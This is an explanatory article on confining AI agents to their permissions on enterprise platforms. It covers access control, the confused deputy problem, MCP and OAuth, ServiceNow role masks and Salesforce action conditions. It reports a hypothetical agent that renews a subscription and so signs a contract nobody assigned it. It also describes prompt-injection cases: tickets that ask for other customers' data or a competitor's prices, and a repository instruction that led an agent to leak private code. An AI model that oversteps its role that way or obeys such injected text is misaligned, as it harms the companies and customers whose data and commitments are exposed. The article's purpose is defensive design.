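# Keeping AI agents within their permissions on shared software platforms

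## What is a permission boundary, and why is an AI agent hard to keep inside one?

Companies run much of their daily business on shared platforms, such as ServiceNow, Salesforce, Microsoft 365 and GitHub, where many people and automated components work on common data. A platform usually consists of modules, such as customer support, sales or human resources (HR), each with its own records, actions and permissions. A permission is a rule that allows one party to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading support tickets. Security engineers call that party a principal, whether it is a person, a program or a service. A principal's permission boundary is the limit beyond which the platform blocks its actions.

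For decades the principals were people and programs with fixed behaviour, but now they also include AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to reach a goal, and it may access several modules in one job.

A company might have a platform with three modules. The support module holds customers' tickets, the sales module holds contracts and prices, and the HR module holds salaries and sick notes. A support clerk reads tickets and sends replies. An HR manager reads and changes personnel records. An outside customer can only open a ticket and see the answer to it. The company then adds an AI support agent, which may only read tickets and draft replies for the clerk to check and send. Keeping the agent within that role depends partly on ordinary permission settings, which use old methods.

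### How a platform decides who may do what

Authentication establishes who is acting, while authorization determines what that person or program may do. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the two. A clerk who types the right password has proved her identity, but the system must still check whether she may open a colleague's salary record.

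The second decision is needed once people with different jobs share a system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline. A reservations clerk can make or cancel a booking for any passenger whose name he can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it goes to a manager of the right rank. Both clerks work on the same bookings and differ only in which operations they may perform.

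Hu and colleagues trace three main methods of making the authorization decision:

| Method | What the platform compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control list | The principal's identity with a list for that record | The list for the salary file includes the HR manager but not the clerk |
| Role-based access control | The principal's role with the permissions of that role | Anyone in the role "support clerk" can read tickets |
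| Attribute-based access control | Attributes of the principal, the record and the circumstances with a written rule | A clerk can read tickets from her own region during working hours |

The first two are in a sense special cases of the third, since identity and role are themselves attributes. They also become outdated. If nobody removes names from a list, people accumulate access from jobs they have left. Roles handle conditions such as location or recent training poorly, so administrators create ever narrower roles, a problem known as role explosion. Attribute rules handle such conditions better, but keeping the attributes accurate requires substantial infrastructure. All three methods can apply to software as well as to people. Hu and colleagues add a condition that matters a great deal for agents: a computer must always act on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to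 take that action.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Under this principle, the support agent would get read access to tickets but no access to the HR module, even if a general-purpose account might be more convenient. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine afterwards.

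Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the platform to check every access to every object. The platform checks an agent's right to open a ticket even if the agent opened another one a second ago. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then. They also wanted systems to refuse any access that no rule allows. A mistake in such a system tends to block somebody, who notices, whereas a mistake in a system that lists only what it forbids tends to let somebody through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

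### The confused deputy

A platform can follow most of this advice and still do harm on behalf of the wrong person. The classic case comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers to many customers at once. Hardy (1988) described it in *The Confused Deputy* about eleven years later, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in its system directory, SYSX, where the statistics file was stored. The billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the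 request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none worked. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Nor could it refuse to write in SYSX, since some users might have legitimate access to that directory. Banning the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have had to update the ban for each new one. Their code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler its extra licence.

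Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which one a particular write relied on. (Authority here means everything a principal can actually read or cause through all its permissions and credentials.) The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The customer then gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it to give.

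A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare's operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, but it needed to check whether the customer could. Least privilege would have helped only partly. A licence covering only the statistics file would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and overwritten it.

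The support agent can make the same mistake. The outside customer has no access to the HR module, but if the agent does, the customer may be able to reach it through the agent just by writing the right thing in a ticket.

### How an agent works, and what it reads

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that act for a user by calling tools in a loop. Suppose the clerk asks for a draft reply to a complaint about a late delivery. The software around the model, usually called a harness, sends the model this request and a list of tools. The model outputs text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a call to read the ticket. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model might then call a tool to search for the customer's earlier tickets, and the loop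 continues until the model produces a draft. Since the model outputs only text, the harness and the tools do the reading and writing, using whatever credentials they hold. Those credentials may belong to the agent or to the user it works for.

Developers used to build a custom connection for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single open standard, MCP, to replace them. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits. Under MCP, a platform runs a server that offers tools, and the agent's harness contains a client. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required input format. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call and the server returns the result.

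Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. The specification requires servers to implement access controls and allows them to show each caller only the tools that its permissions cover. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, note that MCP's authorization standard covers authentication and coarse scopes of access. Finer limits have to come from the platform or another mechanism. A company that connects its support module through MCP gives the agent a way to reach the tickets, but still has to decide which operations the agent may perform on them.

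Everything that comes back along that route also enters the model's input. This allows prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. The outside customer might write, below an ordinary complaint, that the reply should include the ten most recent tickets from other customers. The model receives the clerk's request and the customer's text in one stream. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data unless the application's design enforces the difference. The centre calls attacks like the customer's indirect, to distinguish them from hostile commands typed straight into a chat.

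Any record an agent reads can mislead it, whereas a customer could mislead the compiler at Tymshare only through the one name the customer supplied. The security company Semgrep drew the parallel with Hardy's story in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) and predicted that agents would multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates".

Developers try to train models to ignore instructions found in data, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that following such instructions is often what the user wants. For example, an agent summarising a reported software fault may discover that the fault depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. Even a tool's description is an instruction from outside. A useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of identifying an instruction's source. Moreover,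 if a model correctly refuses improper access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component. They have not proved this, but their judgement is a strong reason to put the boundary outside the model.

### The same invoice, handled three ways

An agent can also act outside its role when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor's record, and decides whether to refer anything unusual to a superior. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, chooses among its tools and adapts when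 information is missing. All three can produce the same payment when the invoice is routine and approved.

Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee recognises a renewal as a new commitment and escalates it. The conventional software stops because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and try to pay. If the vendor is permitted and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes every check. But renewing also means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

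OpenAI invented this case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often agents behave this way. It does show how much companies have relied on limits that appear in no permission table. The employee was limited by judgement, and the fixed program by having no code for renewing anything. An agent may well try to use access it doesn't need, but the fixed program never did. A company could therefore often give such a program far more access than it needed without harm, unless it had a customer like the one at Tymshare.

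OpenAI's guide recommends giving an agent only the authority its task requires, with independent approval for any new commitment. It is hard to work out what the task requires. The maker of a phone app can declare its permissions in advance, because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a user who tells a browser agent to comment on a particular entry in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that entry and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the right permissions change. By then the agent has also read text that strangers may have written, which could mislead both the agent and any software that derives the new permissions from everything in the agent's input.

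An agent may also have several ways to reach the same goal. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, and permission to read them does not necessarily include permission to share them. The agent might not choose a route until it has seen intermediate results, by which time someone has already granted its permissions. Narrow permissions can prevent it from finishing, while broad ones can allow routes that the user would have refused. A person may also withdraw approval for a message while it is still waiting to be sent.

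The support agent's role fits in one line, but it is still hard to control where the data it reads ends up. OpenAI discusses almost the same arrangement, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. A clerk who approves each message before it leaves can limit what the agent sends. But the agent has already read the records by then, and their contents could still get out through any other permitted path. An ordinary permission controls access to the data. Controlling where the data may go afterwards requires information-flow control, which uses labels on the data.

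## How do shared platforms limit what an automated component may do?

Before the support agent can read a record, the platform runs a series of checks, most of which also apply to people. When the clerk asks for a reply to the late-delivery complaint, the model calls the tool that reads the ticket. The platform must then identify which company's data the call concerns, followed by the module, the type of record, the individual record, the fields and the operation. ServiceNow documents these checks in detail, so the example below places the clerk's tickets in its incident table.

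### One request, check by check

The outermost check separates one customer company, or tenant, from another. ServiceNow is designed to give each tenant a dedicated database, according to *ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks*, a risk rating by the security company Adversa AI. The support agent's calls therefore go to its own company's data, and nothing a customer writes in a ticket can make the agent retrieve another company's tickets unless this separation fails.

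The next limit applies to the module, which ServiceNow calls an application scope. ServiceNow's *Define cross-scope access to an application resource* describes a setting, "This application scope only", that lets a table's owner block scripts from other applications. An owner who opens the table to other applications can still choose which operations they may run on it. A support script that tried to read salaries would fail at this level if the owner of the HR tables had restricted them to the HR module.

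The calling application has a setting too, with three options in ServiceNow's *Runtime access tracking*. With "None", the platform keeps no record of calls to other applications. With "Tracking", it records and allows every call made during development. Only "Enforcing" blocks calls until an administrator approves them. Developers have to run all of an application's logic before release so that the platform can compile the list of calls. They can do this for a fixed script but can't try every combination of scripts an agent might choose.

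Administrators set the remaining permissions with access control lists. ServiceNow's *Explore Access Control Lists* describes a rule as an object, an operation and the conditions for allowing it. One example lets users update an incident only if they are logged in, they hold the "itil" role and the incident is still open. An administrator can apply a rule to a whole table or only to certain records, such as incidents of the highest priority. A table rule can keep the support agent out of a type of record altogether, and record conditions can keep it out of closed tickets or those of another region.

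Fields have their own rules, and a request must pass both the table rule and the field rule. So the agent may receive the text of the complaint without the customer's phone number. ServiceNow runs this check twice. Before the database query, it can consider only the user's roles because it has no records to examine yet. After the query, it tests the conditions and scripts against each record returned.

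Finally, the platform checks the operation. If the agent may read tickets but not write them, the platform refuses its updates, whether they come from a form or from calls by other software. This matters for agents because their tools mostly work through such calls.

Saltzer and Schroeder advise refusing any access that no rule allows, but ServiceNow grants a request if no rule matches it. A rule that matches but is empty denies everyone. ServiceNow considers requests without a matching rule rare, because default rules protect all operations on records. If two rules share a place in the processing order, a user needs to pass only one, so a broad rule can admit users whom a strict one would refuse.

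In Salesforce, the default level of record access is the minimum everyone gets, and every other sharing rule can only widen it, according to the company's *Mastering your org's sharing configuration with Setup with Agentforce*. An administrator who wants to keep an agent away from some records therefore has to start from a restrictive default.

### Narrowing the agent's roles

All these checks depend on the roles that accompany the call. An access control list on the agent itself controls only who may call it. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns against the common mistake of relying on such a list to limit what the agent does afterwards, which depends on the identity the agent runs under. The agent can run as an "AI user", an account with its own fixed roles, or as a "dynamic user", which takes on the roles of whoever called it.

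For agents that borrow the caller's roles, ServiceNow offers a further limit called role masking. The administrator draws up a list of approved roles, and the agent runs only with those that the caller also holds. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* describes this as an intersection, which mathematicians write as ∩ and which contains whatever two sets have in common:

agent's roles = caller's roles ∩ approved roles

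Suppose the approved list for the support agent contains "ticket reader", "help-article reader" and, by mistake, "HR reader". The clerk holds "ticket reader", "ticket writer" and "help-article reader". When she calls the agent, it runs as "ticket reader" and "help-article reader". It cannot write tickets, although she can. The mistaken HR entry has no effect because a mask never adds a role the caller lacks.

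Then the HR manager, who can read tickets and personnel records, asks the same agent to summarise a ticket. Both of her roles are on the list, so the agent can now read personnel records too. The mistake was harmless while only clerks used the agent. A company that tests a mask should therefore test it with its most privileged users.

ServiceNow can apply masks at three levels: to a workflow, to an agent that the workflow calls, and to some of the agent's tools. At each level, the platform checks whether the remaining roles permit the call, then applies the next mask. Each additional mask can only remove roles. But if the workflow runs as an AI user, the agent's mask starts from that user's roles instead of the caller's, so the caller can start work under roles they don't hold. ServiceNow presents this as a way to provide elevated access.

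These limits also depend on the platform's settings. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* says that role masking is on by default and warns that without it, agents inherit all of the caller's roles. An administrator with sufficient rights can still exempt a particular agent by ticking "allow all roles", according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. New installations also refuse calls to any agent that has no explicit rule, but companies that upgrade an existing installation get this restriction only if they opt in. Long-standing customers may therefore be running agents under the looser default.

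Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, uses the same arithmetic in its permissions boundaries. An administrator attaches one policy that grants permissions to a program's identity and another, the boundary, that sets the most such a grant can confer. The program can do only what both allow:

effective permissions = granted permissions ∩ boundary

| | Read tickets | Write tickets | Read contracts | Read salaries |
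|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Boundary | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Effective | yes | no | yes | no |

If a hurried developer later grants the program every permission, its effective permissions grow only as far as the boundary. The program still can't write tickets, but it can now read salaries, because the boundary always allowed that. A boundary limits the damage from a careless grant only if it is as narrow as the program's role and the program can't change it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), note that AWS sorts every action into one of five classes: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. An agent rarely needs Permissions management, which might let it remove its own limits.

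### Limiting which actions the model can choose

Salesforce combines permissions on data with limits on which operations are shown to the model. In Agentforce, its product for building agents, an agent has a user record and a profile, much as an employee does, according to Salesforce's *Build Secure and Compliant AI Agents*. Administrators specify which types of record and which fields the agent may use. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* recommends granting this access through permission sets, which are bundles of permissions that can be assigned separately, and reviewing them regularly. A contributor to Salesforce's community forum suggests checking what the agent's user account can actually open.

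The builder then divides the agent into subagents, each with one area of work. (Salesforce called them topics until April 2026, according to Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the product.) A support agent might have one subagent for general questions and another for orders. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, each subagent has its own actions, which can start an automated workflow, fill in a prompt template or run code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. Subagents don't share actions, so giving the order subagent a refund action doesn't give it to the subagent for general questions.

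A builder can also attach a condition to an action. In Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern*, the action that creates a return is available only if the order is eligible and the agent has its number. Otherwise the platform hides the action from the model. Salesforce recommends this because a customer might persuade the model to use a feature, or the model might lose track of the rules in a long conversation. Because the model can call any available action, even if nobody has told it to, an instruction to use the refund action sparingly does not limit the model the way a condition does.

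The condition is only as reliable as the data it checks. If the platform marks a customer as verified once they enter a name and an order number, an impostor who has both can unlock the action. Salesforce's guidance therefore separates public actions, such as answering product questions, from private ones, such as changing account details, which require the user to log in or prove their identity another way.

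Tools from outside the platform need a further check. Salesforce's *Summer '26 Release Architect Highlights* describes how administrators register an outside MCP server and select the tools that agents may use. If a tool's description later changes significantly, the platform blocks the action and alerts the administrator. This prevents a once-trusted server from passing new instructions to the model through a description, but a tool with an unchanged description can still return hostile text.

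Platforms can also differ in when they check permissions. Agentforce Coworker, an assistant for employees, edits records with the employee's own permissions. It doesn't check them until the employee confirms the action, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*. It can therefore propose a change that the employee isn't allowed to make.

Microsoft sets agents' permissions differently across its products. In Business Central, its accounting and operations software, an agent gets explicit permission sets. An administrator can record which permissions a workflow uses and build a set from the recording, or assign the agent an existing set as though it were an employee. Recording is a practical way to find out what a routine task needs. An employee's set is quicker to assign, but it covers everything that employee does. Microsoft 365 Copilot,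 the assistant in Microsoft's office software, works from what the signed-in user can already open. Agents that companies build in Copilot Studio can connect to data with the credentials of either the user or the person who built the agent.

### Forty tools for a two-tool job

On GitHub, where developers store and change software, an agent's authority can far exceed what its task requires. GitHub stores each project's files and their history in a repository. A program gets access with a token, a string of characters that replaces a password and gives the program some or all of the token owner's rights.

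Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects through GitHub's MCP server. Its user asks it to summarise one repository's open issues (reported faults and requests), which requires two read-only tools. But if the user has supplied a classic token with the "repo" scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 for writing, and they work on all the repositories open to that user.

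The agent's excess permissions grow with the number of repositories the user can reach. If the user can reach 25, and each of the 16 writing tools works in all of them, the agent could make changes through 400 combinations of tool and repository, none of which the task requires.

Hiding the unneeded tools from the model would help only in part, because the token would keep its full scope and the MCP server could still use all of it. A better solution is GitHub's fine-grained token, which the user can restrict to read access on the one repository. Parkinson and colleagues judge that such a token would have stopped a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code.

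But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might concern a different repository. Somebody has to issue a new token each time, so people choose a broad one instead. GitHub's roles for people (Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin) don't solve this, because an agent may need a different role for each task.

Excess permissions were common before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to repositories), in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. They also cite a security vendor's analysis in which people and programs across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. The vendor has an interest in reporting a striking figure, but the workflow study also found widespread excess privileges in a very large sample.

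| Platform | Whose permissions apply | How an administrator or user can narrow them | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | The caller's, or those of an AI user | A list of approved roles | An AI user keeps all its roles |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Those of the agent's account or of the employee | Permission sets, separate actions for each subagent, conditions | The model can call any available action |
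| Microsoft Business Central | Those in the agent's permission sets | A set built from a recorded workflow | An employee's set may be too broad |
| GitHub, in the example from Parkinson and colleagues | The token owner's, within the token's scope | A fine-grained token | A classic token covers every repository the owner can reach |

### Code that runs with system rights

Role masks and permission sets limit an agent only if the platform checks them whenever a tool opens a record. Many tools skip this check because their code runs with the system's rights instead of the user's.

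Developers often need such code, for example to update a field that users can see but not edit, such as a ticket's closing time. On ServiceNow, server scripts commonly reach the database through a component named GlideRecord. According to O'Reilly's *Scripting and access controls*, a chapter from an older handbook, GlideRecord does not enforce security rules, so the script's author has to add any check on the user's rights. ServiceNow also offers a version that does the same work and enforces the access control lists, but developers have to know about it and choose it. ServiceNow's *Require AJAXGlideRecord ACL checking [Updated in Security Center 1.3]* recommends this version as one remedy.

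Salesforce had a similar default for years and changed it in 2026. Up to version 66.0 of its programming interface, Apex code ran in system mode, as if the user had most permissions and could see every field. From version 67.0 it runs in user mode unless the developer specifies otherwise, according to Salesforce's *Securing Data in Apex Controllers*. By default, the new version also applies the rules on sharing individual records.

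The change gives only partial protection. Code written for an earlier version keeps the old behaviour until a developer moves it to the new one. Salesforce notes that triggers, which are code that runs automatically when a record changes, will always use system mode. User mode also makes little difference if the user is an account with broad access, which companies often create to connect two systems. Salesforce advises developers to test upgraded code as a user with few rights, since passing tests under the old default doesn't show that the code works under the new one.

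ServiceNow's flows, which are automated sequences of steps, let a component cross from one module to another without anyone changing a permission. A flow can run as the system user or as the person who started it, and in the second case it can have additional roles of its own. An agent can call a flow as a tool. ServiceNow's *Flow roles* says that "Flow roles override AI agent roles", so the agent's mask does not apply inside the flow.

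Suppose the company gives its support agent a tool that looks up when a customer's contract expires. The tool is a flow that runs with system rights and reads the contract table in the sales module. The mask allows the agent to read tickets and nothing else, and an auditor who examines its roles will find no access to sales. But the agent can now obtain contract data whenever it calls the flow. Its actual reach is a union, written ∪, which contains everything in either set:

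agent's reach = what its masked roles allow ∪ what its tools can do with their own rights

Masks shrink the left-hand side of the union. Each new tool with rights of its own can enlarge the right-hand side.

The flow's design determines how much this matters. A flow that returns only the expiry date for the customer who opened the ticket reveals little. But if a flow accepts any company's name and returns the whole contract, the outside customer could write a competitor's name in the ticket and perhaps receive its prices. That flow would be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. A reviewer should therefore check what the agent can put into each such flow and what comes back, as well as the agent's roles.

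ServiceNow limits what flows can do, but its documentation is inconsistent about how far those limits go. Developers can't assign a flow the general administrator role or an application's own administrator role. According to one ServiceNow page, a flow running as the system can reach all records except those in applications that have their own administrator role, such as HR. Elsewhere, ServiceNow warns that the right to design flows is equivalent to the administrator role, because the system user has access to all tables and database operations. A company that stores salary data on the platform should test whether a flow running as the system can read it.

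A platform can also confine the extra rights to the step that needs them. ServiceNow suggests moving that step into a subflow, a smaller flow that the main one calls. The subflow runs with its own roles, and the platform withdraws them when control returns to the main flow. The remaining steps then run with the user's roles, unless the developer has given the main flow roles of its own.

### Flaws in the platform underneath

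All of these settings depend on the platform's own code to enforce them. On 27 August 2026, ServiceNow disclosed critical flaws in that code. Its record of one flaw, publicly catalogued as MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in GraphQL Composite Data API* (2026), concerns an interface that other software uses to exchange data with the platform. According to ServiceNow's advisory text in *CVE-2026-18885* (2026), an entry listed by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, someone who had not logged in could in certain circumstances run code on the platform and read or change data.

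Two more of the flaws required no login. One let an outsider create or modify data and so gain higher privileges, as ServiceNow explains in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026). The other, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-74820* (2026), let an outsider send commands directly to the database behind the platform. Such an attacker does not need to mislead an agent or find a badly configured flow. Even a perfect role mask on the support agent would not protect the tickets, because the attacker's commands never pass through the agent.

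ServiceNow installed the fixes on the systems it hosts and said it knew of no malicious exploitation. Companies that run the software on their own machines had to install the fixes themselves. Jason Brown of the security company iCOUNTER told SecurityWeek that this takes weeks in many organisations.

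## Whose authority does an agent use, and what happens when it passes work on?

A platform checks every call against some principal's permissions, so a company that installs an agent has to decide whose permissions the agent will use. The support agent can act as the clerk who calls it, as the developer who built it, through a service account that several programs share, or under its own identity.

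### Four identities for one agent

Suppose the developer also looks after the sales module and can read tickets and contracts, while the shared account serves the payroll program and so can read tickets and salaries.

| The agent acts as | What it can reach | What the log shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who calls it | Tickets for the clerk, personnel records as well for the HR manager | The user, even if the agent chose the action | A hostile ticket can misuse everything the user can open |
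| The person who built it | Tickets and contracts, whoever calls | The developer, who may have been asleep | The clerk can obtain contract prices through the agent |
| A shared service account | Tickets and salaries | The account, but not which program used it | One stolen password exposes the data of every program on the account |
| Itself | Whatever the company has given this agent | The agent, but not necessarily the caller | Callers can obtain data through the agent that they may not open themselves |

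An agent that acts with its caller's permissions can't give a clerk who uses it anything she couldn't already open. But when an HR manager uses the agent, investigators can't tell the manager's own edits from the agent's unless the platform records both names.

Letting an agent act as its developer is convenient because the developer connects it once and every colleague can then use it. But each colleague also gets the developer's access through the agent. If the developer moves to the HR team, the agent may gain access to personnel records without anyone changing its settings. If she leaves and the company closes her account, the agent stops working.

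OpenAI advises companies not to give agents shared or long-lived credentials. A theft does more damage when one store of credentials gives access to many systems. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that routes companies' requests to model providers and holds keys for dozens of AI services. The attackers took cloud credentials, keys and database passwords affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

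The usual recommendation now is to give each agent its own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon and several security companies, requires each agent to have exactly one stable identifier. An administrator can then review the agent's permissions in one place. But if the agent is allowed to read contracts, a clerk who isn't can get them by asking the agent, which makes it a confused deputy.

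The log also needs more than the agent's name. OpenAI recommends a record that links the person or system that started the work to the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. If a customer received a reply by mistake, an investigator could see from this record that the clerk had asked only for a draft but the agent had called the sending tool.

### Requiring permission from both sides

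A company can combine the first arrangement with the last. The agent has its own identity and permissions, each request also carries the caller's identity, and the platform allows an action only if both may perform it:

agent's authority = agent's own permissions ∩ caller's permissions

Suppose a support agent is allowed to read tickets, read help articles and draft replies, and an HR manager is allowed to read tickets and read or change personnel records. When she calls the agent, it can only read tickets, the only permission they share, so a hostile ticket can't get it to open the personnel records. As with ServiceNow's role masks, if the agent has been given a permission by mistake, a caller who lacks that permission can't use it through the agent.

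The rule does not prevent misuse within the overlap. For example, when the HR manager calls an HR agent, the agent is allowed to read every salary, and an attacker could use a hostile document to exploit that access.

The rule is also too strict for some ordinary work. The outside customer has no right to open delivery records, so the rule would stop the agent from telling the customer when a parcel will arrive. The company would have to make an exception, such as a tool with its own rights that returns only the delivery date.

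In a group chat with both the clerk and the HR manager, an agent that uses the HR manager's permissions could expose personnel records to the clerk. Using only the permissions that both people hold prevents this, but the HR manager then gets less help than she would in a private chat.

Scheduled work has no caller. Suppose the agent summarises unanswered tickets at two every morning. The company could let it keep a credential from the clerk who set up the job, but the agent would then be using her authority while she sleeps, and perhaps after she has changed jobs. The agent could instead act on its own behalf, which Kasselman and colleagues recognise as legitimate, and only its own permissions would then limit it. The second option seems safer if the company creates a separate identity for the job that can only read open tickets and write one summary.

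### How a user lends an agent part of her access

OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, lets a user give an agent a token limited to named scopes, such as reading tickets. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies version 2.1 of the standard to agents. For the clerk, the procedure works as follows:

1. The client in the agent's harness sends the ticket server a request without a token. The server refuses and replies with the scope required and directions for finding the authorization server, which issues tokens.
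2. The client opens a browser page at the authorization server, where the clerk logs in and agrees to the scope.
3. The authorization server returns a temporary code through the browser, and the client exchanges it for an access token. The client has to name the ticket server as the place where it will use the token. It also presents a secret that it created before step 2, so a thief who intercepts the code can't redeem it.
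4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the ticket server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server.

The check in step 4 prevents one server from misusing a user's access to another. If the ticket server could forward the clerk's token to other services, a careless or hostile server might use it to act there in her name. The specification therefore forbids servers from accepting or passing on tokens meant for other services.

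An agent often discovers halfway through a task that it needs more access. If the support agent tries to save a draft with a token that covers only reading, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then request a new token, and the specification tells it to include the scopes it requested before:

new request = earlier scopes ∪ missing scopes

On a server that covers both support and sales, an agent might finish a long task with a token that lets it read tickets, write tickets and read contracts, although no single step needed all three permissions. Requesting the existing scopes along with each new one keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs. It also works against least privilege, because this procedure doesn't drop a scope when the step that needed it is over.

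The first request can be too broad as well. If a server doesn't specify which scope it requires, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but whether it does depends on the developer who wrote it.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so companies can also skip the whole procedure. Servers that exchange data with the client through standard input and output take their credentials from the surrounding system instead.

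In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements to authorization in the July revision and considers none of them a fundamentally new concept. One clarifies how clients ask for refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. With a refresh token, an agent can finish a long task after the clerk has logged off. The nightly summary could also use one to run on her authority, with the drawbacks described above. A client that acts on its own behalf, rather than a user's, may abort a request when it lacks a required scope.

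Consenting to each server separately is tedious and leaves the company without a common policy. An extension that the MCP project declared stable in June 2026 moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), when the clerk logs in, the client receives a statement of her identity and exchanges it for an access token, without a consent screen for each server. Administrators can set the policy and monitor its use in one place. But access follows the employee's existing groups and roles, so the HR manager's assistant may receive her HR access unless somebody limits the assistant separately.

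### Tokens for a single task

A scope such as "read tickets" covers far more than one complaint. OpenAI describes a narrower arrangement based on token exchange, in which a program presents one token and receives another with less authority. When the clerk asks for a reply about the late delivery, the company's system creates a task token that identifies her, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that can read the ticket, and must make another exchange to save the draft. The company can refuse either exchange before the agent reads the ticket or saves the draft.

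Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, proposes a broker to handle such exchanges. One part of the broker decides on each request but holds no credentials. The other part holds the credentials and issues tokens only when it receives a signed approval. In Hartman's example, an agent that needs a monitoring service, a database, a ticketing system and a chat service would hold four long-lived credentials at once without a broker. The broker might instead give it a single token that can read monitoring data for 60 seconds, so an attacker who steals the token can't reach the other three services.

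The example is hypothetical, and it is more convincing for a stolen token than for a misled agent. An agent misled by a hostile instruction can go back to the broker and request access to the database. Hartman's broker approves low-risk requests automatically, so it would have to detect that this one doesn't fit the task.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the model access to any credentials, because prompt injection could lead it to disclose them. Keeping the credentials in the harness protects them, but the model can still choose harmful calls for the harness to make.

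### Where the standards stand

No finished standard for agent identity exists. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues in WIMSE, its working group on software identities. By September 2026 a working-group version had replaced it. The July text mostly combines existing standards. It does not specify how to translate an agent's mission, typically a request in ordinary language, into a list of permissions. That translation is the hardest part for an agent that chooses its own steps.

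At a WIMSE meeting in June, Yaron Sheffer supported adopting the draft but said that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that it left its relation to OAuth unclear, according to the IETF's minutes.

In a presentation to the IETF's OAuth group, George Fletcher reported finding 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of which dealt with the mechanics of delegation (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He argued that agents need more than the current token fields, which cover a user and a party acting on the user's behalf. Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that he was seeing many solutions but no agreement on the problem.

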